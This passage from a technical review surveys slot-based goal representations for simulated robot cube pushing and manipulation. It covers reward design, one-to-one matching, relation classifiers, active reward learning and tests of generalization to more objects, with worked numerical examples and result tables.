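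At test time, the agent receives a photograph, and SCALOR turns it into a list of goal slots. The agent works on one slot for a fixed number of steps, then moves to the next unsolved one. It cycles through the list until every puck is close enough to its target or time runs out. This reduces a task with four pucks to four tasks with one puck each, but it assumes that the tasks are independent. If the red puck is already in place and the green puck's target lies just behind it, the arm may knock the red puck away while moving the green one.

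In the comparison with up to four pucks, each puck had an identity label, so matching was trivial. An ordinary learning algorithm failed with three or more pucks. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Zadaianchuk and colleagues used more than 500 training runs to find good settings for that algorithm.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues tested SMORL from camera images with only one and two pucks. When the pucks started at random places, SMORL left them much closer to their targets than two methods that represent the scene as a single vector, but it still did clearly worse than the ordinary algorithm with true coordinates. They suggest this is because SCALOR handles hidden objects badly, produces noisy slots and sometimes detects things that are not there, and because the matching is imperfect. With two pucks, SMORL was still improving after a million steps, so part of the gap may come from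 slow learning.

### Leaving the match to the policy

Haramati and colleagues give the policy all the goal objects at once, without specifying which scene object corresponds to each. Their agent sees a simulated table from the front and the side, and moves a gripper in small steps in three directions to push coloured cubes to the positions shown in a goal image. The encoder, Deep Latent Particles, represents each image as 24 particles, without matching them between the two cameras or between the scene and the goal.

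The policy, which they call the Entity Interaction Transformer, works in four stages:

1. The scene's particles, each with a code for its camera, exchange information through self-attention, in which every particle attends to all the others.
2. Each scene particle then attends to all the goal particles and takes a weighted average of what they contain.
3. The scene's particles exchange information again, now that each carries something about its own target.
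4. A last attention step condenses the set into one vector, and a small network turns that vector into an action.

The second stage matches particles softly, by taking a weighted average over the goal particles. In a simplified version with a single attention head, suppose the red cube's particle gives the red goal particle a weight of 0.9 and the blue one 0.1. With the example's targets of 10 and 50 centimetres, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 centimetres. If a shadow changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the average becomes 34 centimetres, where neither cube belongs. Soft matching can therefore produce an error that strict pairing cannot, though later layers may correct it. The advantage of soft matching is that the policy needs no rule for a cube that one camera cannot see, or for a cube that takes up several particles.

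The third stage differs most from SMORL, whose policy never relates one scene object to another. Haramati and colleagues tested this with a task called Adjacent-Goals, in which the three target positions touch. They trained both methods on ordinary three-cube goals and gave both the cubes' true coordinates and identities. On Adjacent-Goals, their agent brought all three cubes to their targets in 96.3% of attempts and SMORL did so in 71.6%, compared with 97.8% and 93.2% on ordinary goals. Since neither method had to perceive or match anything, the difference on touching targets lies in how they act. Placing the last cube without disturbing the other two requires attention to all three.

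In another task, the cubes must enter a corridor in the right order because it is only one cube wide and the arm cannot pull them out again. On this task, the new agent did significantly better from images than SMORL did with true coordinates. On Adjacent-Goals, where the targets touch and leave less room for errors in position, it succeeded in 71.0% of attempts from images. That was about the same as SMORL with true coordinates and 25 points below its own result with true coordinates. On ordinary goals, using images lowered its success rate by only 6 points.

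### What it costs to score by slots

In all these experiments, the simulator computed the reward from the true distance between each cube and its target, even when the policy worked from images. A real robot does not have this reward, so Haramati and colleagues also trained their agent with a reward computed from the particles.

The Chamfer reward adapts the Chamfer distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points are. The standard distance pairs each point with its nearest neighbour in the other set and averages the gaps in both directions. The Chamfer reward instead pairs each scene particle with the goal particle most similar in appearance, then measures the difference between their positions. Scene particles paired with the same goal particle together count once, so a cube with three particles does not count three times. The same calculation is repeated from the goal particles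 to the scene particles. The reward is the negative sum of the two results, averaged over the cameras.

A particle with no sufficiently similar partner adds a penalty, as in SMORL. Otherwise the agent could raise its reward by pushing cubes off the table or hiding them. To exclude the arm from the calculation, Haramati and colleagues trained a small classifier on particles from 20 images, which took five minutes to label.

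In the example with two cubes, shadow raises this reward even though nothing moves. In good light, each cube is matched to its own target, 30 centimetres away, so each search direction contributes 30 and the reward is −60. In shadow, with a threshold of 7, the search from the goal to the scene still pairs the cubes correctly and contributes 30. The search from the scene to the goal matches both cubes to the blue goal cube, which is 10 centimetres from the red cube and 30 from the blue one, so it contributes an average of 20. The reward is then −50.

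Suppose the agent now correctly pushes the red cube 5 centimetres towards its own target. The goal-to-scene part improves from 30 to 27.5, but the scene-to-goal part worsens from 20 to 22.5, so the total stays at −50. While the shadow lasts, the reward gives the agent no incentive to push the red cube either way.

The results with the two rewards differ considerably. In both cases, the agent works from images and only the reward during training changes.

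| Task | Reward during training | Attempts with every cube in place | Share of cubes in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cubes | True distances | 96.8% | 98.3% |
| 2 cubes | Chamfer reward | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 cubes | True distances | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| 3 cubes | Chamfer reward | 58.0% | 82.2% |

The drop from 91.9% to 58.0% with three cubes looks severe partly because one misplaced cube makes the whole attempt a failure. The chance that an individual cube ends in place falls from 97% to 82.2%. If the cubes succeeded independently, all three would end in place 56% of the time (0.822³), which is close to the measured 58%.

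Haramati and colleagues believe that the rest comes from noise in the particles and from cubes that are hidden from a camera, which make the reward inconsistent. When the arm passes in front of a cube, the reward the agent learns from drops for a reason unrelated to what the agent did to the cube. With more cubes, at least one is more likely to be hidden. If each of three cubes were hidden a tenth of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be hidden 27% of the time.

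The results for SMORL fit this explanation. Haramati and colleagues rebuilt SMORL with their own encoder and two cameras, and trained it with its own image-based reward. With two cubes, SMORL scored 83.8% and their agent scored 76.5%. SMORL's reward concerns only one cube at a time, so a second, hidden cube does not affect the reward. With three cubes, SMORL scored 50.9% and their agent scored 58.0%, possibly because the cubes were more often in each other's way.

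The robot arm sometimes hides objects from the camera, and some simulated benchmarks avoid this by making the arm transparent. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* made the arm opaque in the environments it adapted and added more cameras. A reward that works with a transparent arm has not been tested against the most common obstruction on a real table.

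### The cheapest one-to-one pairing

Both searches above allow two scene cubes to choose the same goal cube. Hungarian matching rules this out. It considers only pairings in which each goal slot gets exactly one scene slot, and picks the one with the smallest total distance. In Nazirjonov and colleagues' notation, the cost of a scene with K slots is

J = min_π (1/K) Σ_k ‖ẑ_k − z_π(k),goal‖²

where ẑ_k is a slot of the scene and π runs over every way of ordering the goal's slots. With four slots there are 24 orderings, and with eight there are 40,320. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

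In the shadow example, the correct pairing has a total appearance distance of 6.1 + 1.0 = 7.1, and the swapped pairing has 4.5 + 8.9 = 13.4. The shaded red cube is closer in appearance to the blue goal than to the red one, but the blue cube matches the blue goal so much better that the correct pairing has the lower total. A one-to-one rule can correct an error about one cube when the other matches are clear. It can also cause an error, because every slot must be matched. If a yellow cube has replaced the blue one, the yellow cube gets the blue cube's target.

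Spieler and colleagues use this matching in Slot-MPC, whose world model predicts the slots of the scene after a sequence of actions. The agent matches the predicted slots to the goal slots, and the cost of the action sequence is the sum of squared distances between partners. Since the world model is a neural network, the agent can compute how a small change to each action would change this cost, and improve the actions step by step:

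a ← a − η ∇J

Here a is the whole sequence of actions, ∇J the gradient of the cost and η the step size. The agent updates the sequence three times, carries out only the first action, then looks at the scene again and replans. This method is called model predictive control, which gives the system its name. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) uses the same matching but searches differently, sampling 300 action sequences at a time and scoring each with its world model.

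Slot-MPC computes distance over the whole slot, and SAVi's slots mix colour and position, so the matching can go wrong when the goal is to swap two cubes. Suppose the red cube (8, 1) stands at 50 centimetres and the blue cube (1, 5) at 10, and the goal is to swap their positions. A third number in the slot records position, with each centimetre counting as 0.25. In the correct pairing, each cube differs from its goal by 1 in colour and by 10 in position, so the two distances add up to 20.1. In the swapped pairing, the positions agree and only the colours differ, for a total of 16.6. The matching therefore assigns the red cube to the blue goal, and the cubes appear to be in the right places already.

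If each centimetre counted as 0.2 instead, the correct pairing would have the lower total, 16.1 against 16.6. In a real encoder, the relative weight of colour and distance is learned in training rather than chosen by hand. SMORL and the Chamfer reward avoid the problem by matching on appearance alone, which they can do because their encoders store position separately.

Part of the slot cost is also unrelated to the goal. Spieler and colleagues' encoder uses four slots, which in the block-stacking task describe the background, the gripper and the two cubes. Their cost counts all four, so it also depends on the gripper's pose in the photograph. When they compared the slots' masks instead, success at stacking fell from 42% to 30%, which they attribute to masks favouring the background and large objects over small ones.

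Even a correct pairing can give a misleading distance. If a wall stands between the cube and its target, the cube can be close to the goal but need a long path to reach it. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) compares slot masks with a cost that takes obstacles into account, so states that look close to the goal but are blocked from it score worse.

### How much the planning adds

Spieler and colleagues tested Slot-MPC on four simulated tasks: pressing a button, pulling a lever, stacking one block on another, and placing a square nut on a rod. They trained the world model on recordings of random movements and ran 50 test episodes per task. A separate policy, which they trained to copy expert demonstrations, supplies the first guess for the planner to improve.

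| Method | Button | Lever | Stack | Square nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| The copied policy without planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Planning without the copied policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| One vector for the scene instead of slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Dreamer-v3, which learns from rewards | 64% | 56% | 30% | 0% |
| Goal-conditioned copying of demonstrations | 54% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
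| DINO-WM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Slot-MPC has the best or nearly the best result on every task, but the second row limits what we can conclude about goals. The copied policy receives the current slots and no goal image. It learned the task from demonstrations, and on the button and the lever it does as well alone as with planning. On the two harder tasks, planning towards the goal image added 6 and 4 percentage points, which are three and two episodes out of 50, too few to rule out luck. Spieler and colleagues note that the arm often comes visually close to the goal without applying the last bit of force, which barely changes the distance between slots.

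The comparison between slots and a single vector is more informative. Slots scored 42% for stacking and 22% for the nut, while the single vector scored 20% and 4%. Slots helped where several objects mattered. But the single vector replaced the slots in both the copied policy and the planner, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the matching.

DINO-WM's zeros came from full episodes in which Spieler and colleagues gave no method the robot's joint positions. With goals only 25 steps away, as in DINO-WM's own evaluation, it succeeded 56% of the time on the button and 10% on the lever, against 80% and 86% for Slot-MPC. DINO-WM took about 144 seconds to plan each decision, while Slot-MPC took less than half a second. Even Slot-MPC makes only about two decisions per second, which is slow for an arm that has to react to a slipping object.

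In these tests, the photograph shows the finished task in the robot's own environment. The robot therefore has to match objects between two states of one scene, which is easier than finding the red cube from a photograph of a different table.

### Goals that are relations

A goal such as "red cube left of green cube" needs a test on a pair of objects, which planning research calls a predicate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a hand-written classifier for each spatial relation, with the objects in the scene known in advance.

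A true-or-false test tells a planner when it has finished but not whether it is getting closer. *FORGE-Tree* (2025) therefore gives each relation a penalty that shrinks as the relation comes closer to holding. For "on top of", part of the penalty is the square of the height that A still lacks above B. The same form works for "left of":

φ = [max(0, m − (x_green − x_red))]²

where x is the horizontal position and m the smallest gap that counts. With m at 5 centimetres, the red cube at 40 and the green one at 30, the penalty is 15², or 225. When the arm has moved the red cube to 25, the penalty is zero, and it stays zero anywhere further left.

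*FORGE-Tree* converts the penalty φ into a satisfaction score with a sigmoid, σ(−γφ), where γ sets how steeply the score falls. Since the penalty is never negative, the score cannot exceed 0.5, so a success threshold above 0.5 would never be met.

Hand-written rules need accurate positions and are awkward for relations such as "in" or for objects with irregular shapes. *SORNet* (Yuan, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) instead trains networks to recognise relations from camera images. The user supplies an image of the scene and a small picture of each object of interest, which can come from elsewhere and show the object from another angle or in different light. A transformer processes patches of the scene image together with these pictures and returns one vector per picture, describing that object as it is in the scene. The encoder therefore does the matching, and each picture identifies an object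 as the words "red cube" would in a sentence.

Small networks then predict relations from the vectors. For a relation such as "left of" or "on top of", the network takes two objects' vectors side by side and outputs yes or no. It runs on every ordered pair, so N objects give N(N − 1) predictions per relation. The same network makes six predictions for three cubes and 42 for seven. Yuan and colleagues trained on scenes of four blocks and report almost no loss of accuracy with five to seven.

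The SORNet paper compares SORNet with networks that had learned general image features from large collections and represent the scene as a whole. When these features were kept fixed and only the small relation networks were trained, the other networks did far worse than SORNet. Training everything together narrowed the gap, but SORNet stayed ahead, most clearly in kitchen scenes with varied objects. A whole-scene vector can therefore encode much of the information about relations, but only if the network is trained to put it there.

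Yuan and colleagues also tested SORNet on images of simple shapes whose colours and shapes were combined differently in training and testing. For example, the training images contain red cylinders but no red cubes, and the test images contain red cubes but no red cylinders. SORNet answered 99.0% of questions about relations correctly on familiar combinations and 98.2% on new ones. MDETR, a network that takes its questions as text, fell from 85.0% to 59.6%. The comparison slightly favours SORNet, which receives a picture of each object in the question and doesn't have to work out from words what a red cube looks like. A version of MDETR trained on all combinations reached 98.1% on those that were new to the first version, so MDETR had trouble with the unfamiliar combinations, not the relations.

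To act on these answers, Yuan and colleagues used a planner. The user lists the relations that should hold, SORNet predicts which relations hold now, and the planner finds a sequence of skills, such as picking up and placing, that turns the current relations into the goal relations. They demonstrated this on a real robot with blocks not used in training, but the robot carried out the whole plan without observing the scene again. They also trained a network on SORNet's vectors to predict the direction and distance from the gripper to an object, and used it to steer the arm.

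Learned classifiers of this kind need labels for every relation, which Yuan and colleagues obtained automatically from a simulator. The user also has to know which relation matters before asking for it.

### Which relation was meant

People often show what they want instead of describing it. Suppose someone moves the red cube just left of the green one, with the blue cube a little further right. They may want red left of green, red close to green, or all three in a row. The demonstration fits all three goals, but on a new table they lead to different arrangements.

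Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, resolve this by asking questions. Their method, GEM, represents a goal as a graph. The objects are its nodes, and a line between two objects means that their relation matters. The reward is the average over these lines:

R(s, G) = (1/|E|) Σ r(x_i, x_j), where the sum runs over the lines (i, j) in E

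Here x_i is the state of object i, and r is a learned function that scores one pair. Nobody supplies a list of relations such as "close" or "above". Each line can also be invariant to a change, meaning that the change makes no difference to the goal. Under rotation invariance, only the distance between the two objects matters, and under scale invariance, only the direction matters.

GEM starts with a line between every pair and learns a first reward from the single demonstration. It then repeatedly proposes a simpler goal, either by removing a line or by adding an invariance, and adjusts the reward to fit. To test the proposal, it looks for an arrangement that the new reward rates highly and the old one does not:

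s_q = argmax_s R_new(s) − λ R_old(s)

where λ sets how much the old reward counts. GEM arranges the objects this way and asks the person whether the result is acceptable. If so, it keeps the simpler goal, and if not, it goes back to the previous one.

With the cubes, GEM might first propose that the blue cube is irrelevant and move it to the far corner. The person accepts, and the lines to the blue cube disappear. Next, it might propose that only the distance between red and green matters and place the red cube just behind the green one. The person refuses, so the direction stays in the goal. Finally, it might move the red cube far to the left, and the person accepts. The remaining goal is for red to lie in a certain direction from green, at any distance, which can be carried over to a table with other things on it.

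GEM can also use each accepted change to generate training examples, which reduces the number of questions needed. For example, once it has established that distance is irrelevant, it can vary the distance at random and assign the same reward each time.

Netanyahu and colleagues tested GEM in a two-dimensional simulation of shapes on a surface, with one demonstration per task and a test scene with a different starting arrangement. The agent scored one point for satisfying the goal, minus a small amount for each object it moved. On eight tasks with a simulated person, an agent using the reward learned from the demonstration alone failed to reach the goal in the new scene, and GEM's questions greatly improved the reward. ReQueST, an earlier method that also asks questions, failed to learn a transferable reward on any of the tasks. So did a version of GEM that asked random questions, which suggests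 that the choice of questions matters as much as the answers.

Three people then answered 30 questions each about a ninth task. GEM found that only the distance between two circles mattered, and it did well in the new scene. Each question took about a minute, mostly for retraining, so teaching one relation took around half an hour.

Netanyahu and colleagues deliberately leave perception and planning out of their experiments. They assume a planner that can reach any physically possible arrangement, and they give GEM the true position of every shape. If GEM used slots instead, a person would answer "yes" about the actual table, but GEM would learn from the encoder's description of it. If the encoder had confused two cubes, the answer would teach GEM the wrong relation. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from three with three objects to 45 with ten. Netanyahu and colleagues suggest dropping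 pairs of distant objects without asking the user about them, or using a sentence from the user to guide the search. In the cube example, the word "left" would remove most of the questions.

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) uses several demonstrations instead of questions. Participants studied example arrangements and then placed objects eight times, trying to follow every pattern they had noticed. The method compares these placements with 100 arrangements that follow no instruction, because some regularities, such as objects not overlapping, appear in almost any arrangement and don't indicate what the person wanted. The experiment tested two sources for the 100 arrangements, random placement and people who had received no instruction. Human placements take more work to collect, but without them the method could mistake people's habits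 for part of the goal.

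## Tests with more objects and new combinations

Adding a fourth cube to the table does not change what "red cube left of green cube" means, so an agent that works on slots should be able to handle the extra cube. The most detailed evidence on this comes from simulated cube pushing, where researchers trained agents on one number of cubes and tested them on others.

### From three cubes to six

Haramati and colleagues trained an agent from images on scenes with three cubes, each a different colour from a set of six. They then tested it without further training on scenes with one to six cubes, in 400 episodes for each number. With one or two cubes, it brought every cube to its target in more than 96% of attempts. The table shows the results for three or more cubes. The fourth column gives the success rate to expect if cubes failed independently, calculated as in the previous section by raising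 the measured share of cubes in place to the power of the number of cubes. The fifth column uses the same calculation but keeps the share at its three-cube value.

| Cubes in the test | Attempts with every cube in place | Share of cubes in place | Expected success at that share | Expected success if the share had stayed at 94.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.8% | 94.2% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% | 69.2% | 78.7% |
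| 5 | 57.0% | 87.6% | 51.6% | 74.2% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% | 31.8% | 69.9% |

The three-cube result is lower than the 91.9% in the previous section, probably because that agent always worked with the same three colours.

Success falls by 44 percentage points when the number of cubes rises from three to six. If the agent had placed each cube as reliably as it did with three, success would still have fallen to about 70%. Having more cubes to place therefore explains about 14 of the 44 points, and the other 30 come from placing each cube less reliably. The share of cubes in place falls from 94.2% to 82.6%, which means the share of misplaced cubes triples.

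With four or more cubes, the measured success rate is higher than it would be if each cube failed independently. Failures must therefore tend to happen in the same attempts, as they would if one bad push moved two cubes.

The relevant figure depends on how many cubes the goal involves. The goal image in these tests fixes the positions of all six cubes, but a goal about the red and green cubes involves only those two. If each independently ends in place 82.6% of the time, both do in about 68% of attempts.

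The test does not show why each cube becomes less reliable. Pushing cubes is harder on a crowded table, which could cause failures of skill. Using six cubes also puts all six colours on the table at once, including every pair the encoder might confuse, which could cause failures of reference. Repeating the test with true coordinates and identities would help to separate these causes.

Haramati and colleagues trained the encoder on images of six cubes, so in tests with up to six cubes, only the policy had to generalize.

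### Twelve cubes and three targets

In a second test, Haramati and colleagues trained an agent on a red, a green and a blue cube, then gave it a goal image of three cubes and a table holding twelve cubes, four of each colour. The agent gathered the four cubes of each colour around the target of that colour. It could also do this with colours it had not seen while learning to push. The encoder also had to generalize, from six cubes to twelve, with only 24 particles to describe the cubes and the arm.

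Haramati and colleagues show example runs of this test but report no success rate. A success rate would also need a definition of success, because four red cubes cannot all stand where the goal image shows one. The policy's soft matching allows all four cubes to share the red target, so the agent behaves as if the goal were "all red cubes here". That is useful for sorting, but it would be a mistake if the user wanted one red cube there and the other three left alone.

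In a related demonstration, the goal image contained cubes in colours that were not on the table. The agent ignored those cubes and moved the others to their targets.

### How many cubes to train on

The agent needed three cubes in training to generalize this well. Haramati and colleagues compared agents trained on one, two and three cubes by measuring how far the worst-placed cube ended up from its target, in the simulator's units.

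| Cubes in the test | Trained on 1 cube | Trained on 2 cubes | Trained on 3 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.256 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.287 | 0.091 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.311 | 0.149 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.320 | 0.276 | 0.068 |
| 6 | 0.328 | 0.292 | 0.090 |

The agent trained on one cube fails as soon as there are two, unsurprisingly, since it never had to decide which cube to push or avoid knocking another away. The agent trained on two cubes has to learn this, but it misses by about as much with one extra cube as the three-cube agent does with three extra. Haramati and colleagues believe that three cubes produce many more situations in which one cube gets in the way of another. All three agents used the same encoder and network, so slots alone do not produce the generalization. The training scenes also have to contain the kinds of interference found in the larger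 scenes.

All the agents in these tests also learned from the simulator's true distances. With the Chamfer reward, 82.2% of cubes were in place when there were three. Even if that share stayed the same with six cubes, only about 31% of attempts would succeed.

### What the theorem promises

Haramati and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect generalization, based on the Q-function. This function gives the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts well afterwards. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ for each step into the future. An agent that knows the Q-function can choose the action with the highest value.

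Suppose the value of a scene were simply the average of the values its objects would have alone. If an agent estimated the value of any single cube to within ε, it would also estimate any number of cubes to within ε, because an average of small errors is a small error. But this leaves out any interaction between cubes. The theorem therefore uses a richer form, modelled on attention:

Q(s_1, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) Σ_i Q_i, where Q_i = Σ_j α(s_i, s_j, a) v(s_j, a) / Σ_j α(s_i, s_j, a)

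Here s_i is the state of object i, v is the value of an object by itself, and α is a positive weight for how much object j matters to object i. The theorem has four premises:

1. The true Q-function has this form, with the same v and α for every number of objects.
2. The agent's estimate has this form too.
3. For every number of objects from 1 to M, the estimate is within ε of the truth, in every state and for every action.
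4. For the same numbers of objects, each attention weight, after division by the total, is within δ of the true one.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error with k added objects is then at most

3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) δ / (1 − γ), for k from 1 to M − 1

The bound grows linearly with k, and Haramati and colleagues define compositional generalization for Q-functions as error that grows no faster than this. Whether an estimate meets this definition depends on its form. For example, they construct one that is exact for one and two objects but ignores all but two objects when there are more, so it fits the training scenes perfectly but is wrong with three.

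The limit of M − 1 added objects comes from the proof, which splits a large scene into two smaller ones. For each object, one group contains the first M objects, and the other contains that object and the k added ones. The premises cover only groups of at most M objects, so k + 1 cannot exceed M. The theorem therefore covers an agent trained on up to three cubes in scenes of up to five. The six-cube test is one cube beyond this limit, and covering twelve cubes would require accuracy on every number of cubes up to seven. For an agent trained on one cube, the theorem covers no added cubes.

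The bound is loose. Haramati and colleagues used γ = 0.98, so 1/(1 − γ) is 50 and values range from 0 to 50. For M = 3, the bound is 3ε + 700δ with four cubes and 3ε + 850δ with five. Suppose ε is 0.5, which is 1% of the range, and every attention weight is within δ = 0.01 of its true value. The error can then be as large as 8.5 with four cubes and 10 with five. One clumsy movement usually lowers the value by far less than that, so an error this large could easily change which action looks best. If δ is 0.06, the bound for five cubes exceeds 50, the full range of values, so it rules out no possible error.

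Premise 4 is also hard to check, because nobody knows the true attention weights. A second version of the theorem replaces it with two others: objects must always be in distinguishable states, and the values v of any two objects must differ by at least some λ. The error is then at most

(12(M + k) / (λ(1 − γ)) + 8 / (λ(1 − γ)) + 3) ε

With λ = 1, the bound is about 2,800ε for four cubes and 3,400ε for five, so the bound for five cubes excludes nothing unless the estimate is accurate to within 0.015 on the scale of 50. The new condition on values is also unlikely to hold near the end of a task, because two cubes that are both on their targets should have about the same value.

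A more basic problem with Premise 1 is that one arm can push only one cube at a time. Suppose placing a cube takes ten steps, and each cube gives a reward of 1 per step only once it is in place. With a discount factor of 0.98, a single cube has a value of 0.98¹⁰ × 50, or about 41. In the theorem's form, the value of a scene is a weighted average of such values, so a scene with four of these cubes also has a value of about 41, apart from the effect of the first movement. But the arm places the cubes after 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps, so the true value is about 31. The premise can hold only roughly for this kind of task, and less well as the number of cubes grows.

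Haramati and colleagues point out that the agent's average reward per step falls almost linearly, from −0.175 with three cubes to −0.294 with six, which agrees with the theorem. This is weak support, because the theorem limits how large the error can be but does not predict how reward will change, and even a perfect arm's reward would fall as cubes were added. The theorem is a reason to prefer attention over networks that cannot accept extra objects, but the evidence that the agent works with five or six cubes comes from the tests.

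### Learning from demonstrations

Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024), in *EC-Diffuser*, trained such an agent to copy demonstrations instead of using reward, with the same cube-pushing task and the same kind of encoder. The demonstrations, 2,000 for each number of cubes, came from agents that could read the cubes' true positions, so this method also uses the simulator's privileged information, but before the agent's own training.

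Copying demonstrations is harder with several objects because there is more than one good way to do the task. Three cubes can go to their targets in six orders, and six cubes in 720. If half the demonstrations start with the red cube on the left and half with the green one on the right, a network that outputs a single best guess may average the two and steer between the cubes. Qi and colleagues therefore use diffusion. In training, they add noise to recorded sequences of slots and actions, and a transformer learns to remove it. To plan, the network starts from noise and denoises it step by step into one short sequence of actions and future slots. The agent then acts by model predictive control, as Slot-MPC does.

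They trained this agent on three cubes with colours drawn from six, and tested it on one to six cubes from 96 starting arrangements.

| Cubes in the test | EC-Diffuser, every cube in place | EC-Diffuser, share of cubes in place | Agent trained by reward, every cube in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.3% | 88.6% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 85.8% | 72.3% |
| 5 | 44.8% | 76.7% | 57.0% |
| 6 | 24.0% | 71.1% | 39.8% |

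The two agents perform equally well with three cubes, but the performance of EC-Diffuser, which copies demonstrations, drops more with each added cube. With three cubes, EC-Diffuser's failed attempts ended with about one cube in place on average, while those of the agent trained by reward ended with about two. This may be because an agent that copies demonstrations has little practice recovering from situations the demonstrations don't contain.

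Qi and colleagues also trained Haramati and colleagues' policy network to copy the demonstrations, using the same encoder. It placed 8.4% of the cubes in three-cube scenes, and methods without slots placed 8% to 14%. A diffusion model that used slots but predicted only actions, not future slots, placed 38.5%. Slots alone were not enough, and both diffusion and the prediction of future slots helped. Because the baselines were already failing with three cubes, their low scores with six don't indicate how well a competent agent without slots would generalize.

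The model for these generalization tests had 60 million parameters and took 288 GPU hours to train, compared with 6 million parameters and 12 GPU hours for the version that Qi and colleagues used in their other experiments.

A second test varied the combination of objects and goals. The agent had to turn T-shaped blocks to the orientations in a goal image. It trained on three blocks with three different target orientations, and it was tested on three or four blocks that shared one, two or three targets. Blocks of the same colour had the same target.

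| Blocks and targets | Average error in orientation |
|---|---|
| 3 blocks, 3 targets (as in training) | 47° |
| 3 blocks, 2 targets | 45° |
| 3 blocks, 1 target | 45° |
| 4 blocks, 3 targets | 54° |
| 4 blocks, 2 targets | 53° |
| 4 blocks, 1 target | 54° |

Random orientations would give an error of 90°. The agent's error did not increase with new combinations of goals, and it rose by about 8° with a fourth block. Qi and colleagues accurately describe the drop in performance as slight, but the agent was already 47° off on its training task, so it had not learned that task well. The other methods had errors of about 90° throughout.

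Qi and colleagues also tested EC-Diffuser on FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen in which a robot has to complete four of seven tasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. It completed 3.03 on average, against 2.38 for the best method without slots. The same diffusion model completed 3.34 with slot attention as its encoder. In this kitchen, the slots do not correspond neatly to objects. The particles describe the things that move (the robot, the kettle, a burner and parts of the hinged doors), and one background particle describes everything else. Qi and colleagues find it hard to attribute the better result with slot attention to slots that capture the relevant objects. For a goal such as "microwave open", a slot for the door may be more useful than one for the whole microwave. But these results are for familiar tasks, so we cannot tell from them whether such slots would support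 a new combination of objects.

### When the goal requires a comparison

An agent may not need slots to deal with extra objects. *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses four simple two-dimensional tasks to find out where slots help. The agent is a red ball that moves among coloured shapes. In two tasks, the target is always a blue square, which the agent must touch or push to a corner. In the other two, the target changes from episode to episode, and the agent must find the object that has no duplicate or the object whose colour or shape is unique.

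Agents learned these tasks with different encoders. SLATE is a version of slot attention with a transformer decoder. The convolutional network, which represents the whole image as one vector, was trained directly on the task's reward, while the other encoders in the table were pretrained on images of random scenes.

| What the agent receives | Touch the blue square | Push the blue square | Find the unique object | Find the unique property |
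|---|---|---|---|---|
| True properties of each object | 97.4% | 79.5% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| SLATE slots | 98.5% | 78.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Slot attention | 98.3% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| One vector per image patch | 90.1% | 4.9% | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| One vector, convolutional network | 98.7% | 78.4% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| One vector, autoencoder | 67.4% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 38.7% |

When the target was fixed, the convolutional network did as well as the best slots, since it can learn to detect a blue square and head for it regardless of the other objects. On the comparison tasks, it did no better than picking one of the four objects at random. No fixed pattern identifies the target in these tasks, so the agent has to compare each object with every other, and slots give it separate objects to compare. Image patches did not help, even though the same kind of transformer processed them.

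The tests with new numbers of objects follow the same pattern. In the comparison tasks, agents trained with four objects and were tested with three to six. The SLATE agent found the unique object in 92.3% of attempts with six objects, compared with 95.0% with four. On the task of touching the blue square, the slot agent's success rate fell from 93.7% with three distractors to 90.7% with five, and the convolutional network's fell from 95.7% to 91.0%. Generalizing to more objects did not require slots when the goal was always the same object.

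These losses are much smaller than those in cube pushing. The agent has to reach only one object, so errors do not compound, and the other objects are only obstacles or items to compare. A goal such as "touch the odd one out" therefore tests whether the agent still finds the right object in a larger scene, while pushing six cubes to six places also tests its skill at pushing each cube.

Yoon and colleagues found that the autoencoder had the binding problem. With one object, an agent that used the autoencoder's single vector matched the SLATE agent on both blue-square tasks. With three objects, the autoencoder agent fell to 68.6% for touching and 34.5% for pushing, while the SLATE agent reached 99.2% and 78.7%.

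Success also depends on the network that processes the slots. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the transformer on top of SLATE with a simpler network that takes all the slots as one long list, success on the comparison tasks fell from 98% to about 23%. When the odd object had a colour not seen in training, all the agents that had solved the comparison tasks lost much of their success, including the agent given the objects' true properties.

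### The same pattern in world models

Yoon and colleagues' tasks are flat and simple, but Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024), in *SOLD*, found a similar division in simulated robot manipulation. SOLD learns a world model over slots from SAVi and trains its policy on sequences that the model predicts. The researchers compared it with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two leading methods that represent the scene as a single vector, and with a version of SOLD that had an ordinary encoder instead of slots.

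In four "specific" tasks, the robot had to reach, push or lift a target identifiable by its colour, usually red, with up to four distractors present. In four "distinct" tasks, the scene held three to five objects, and the target was the one with a different colour from the rest.

| Method | Average success, specific tasks | Average success, distinct tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| DreamerV3 | 81.7% | 33.1% |
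| TD-MPC2 | 84.2% | 17.3% |
| SOLD without slots | 55.1% | 6.9% |

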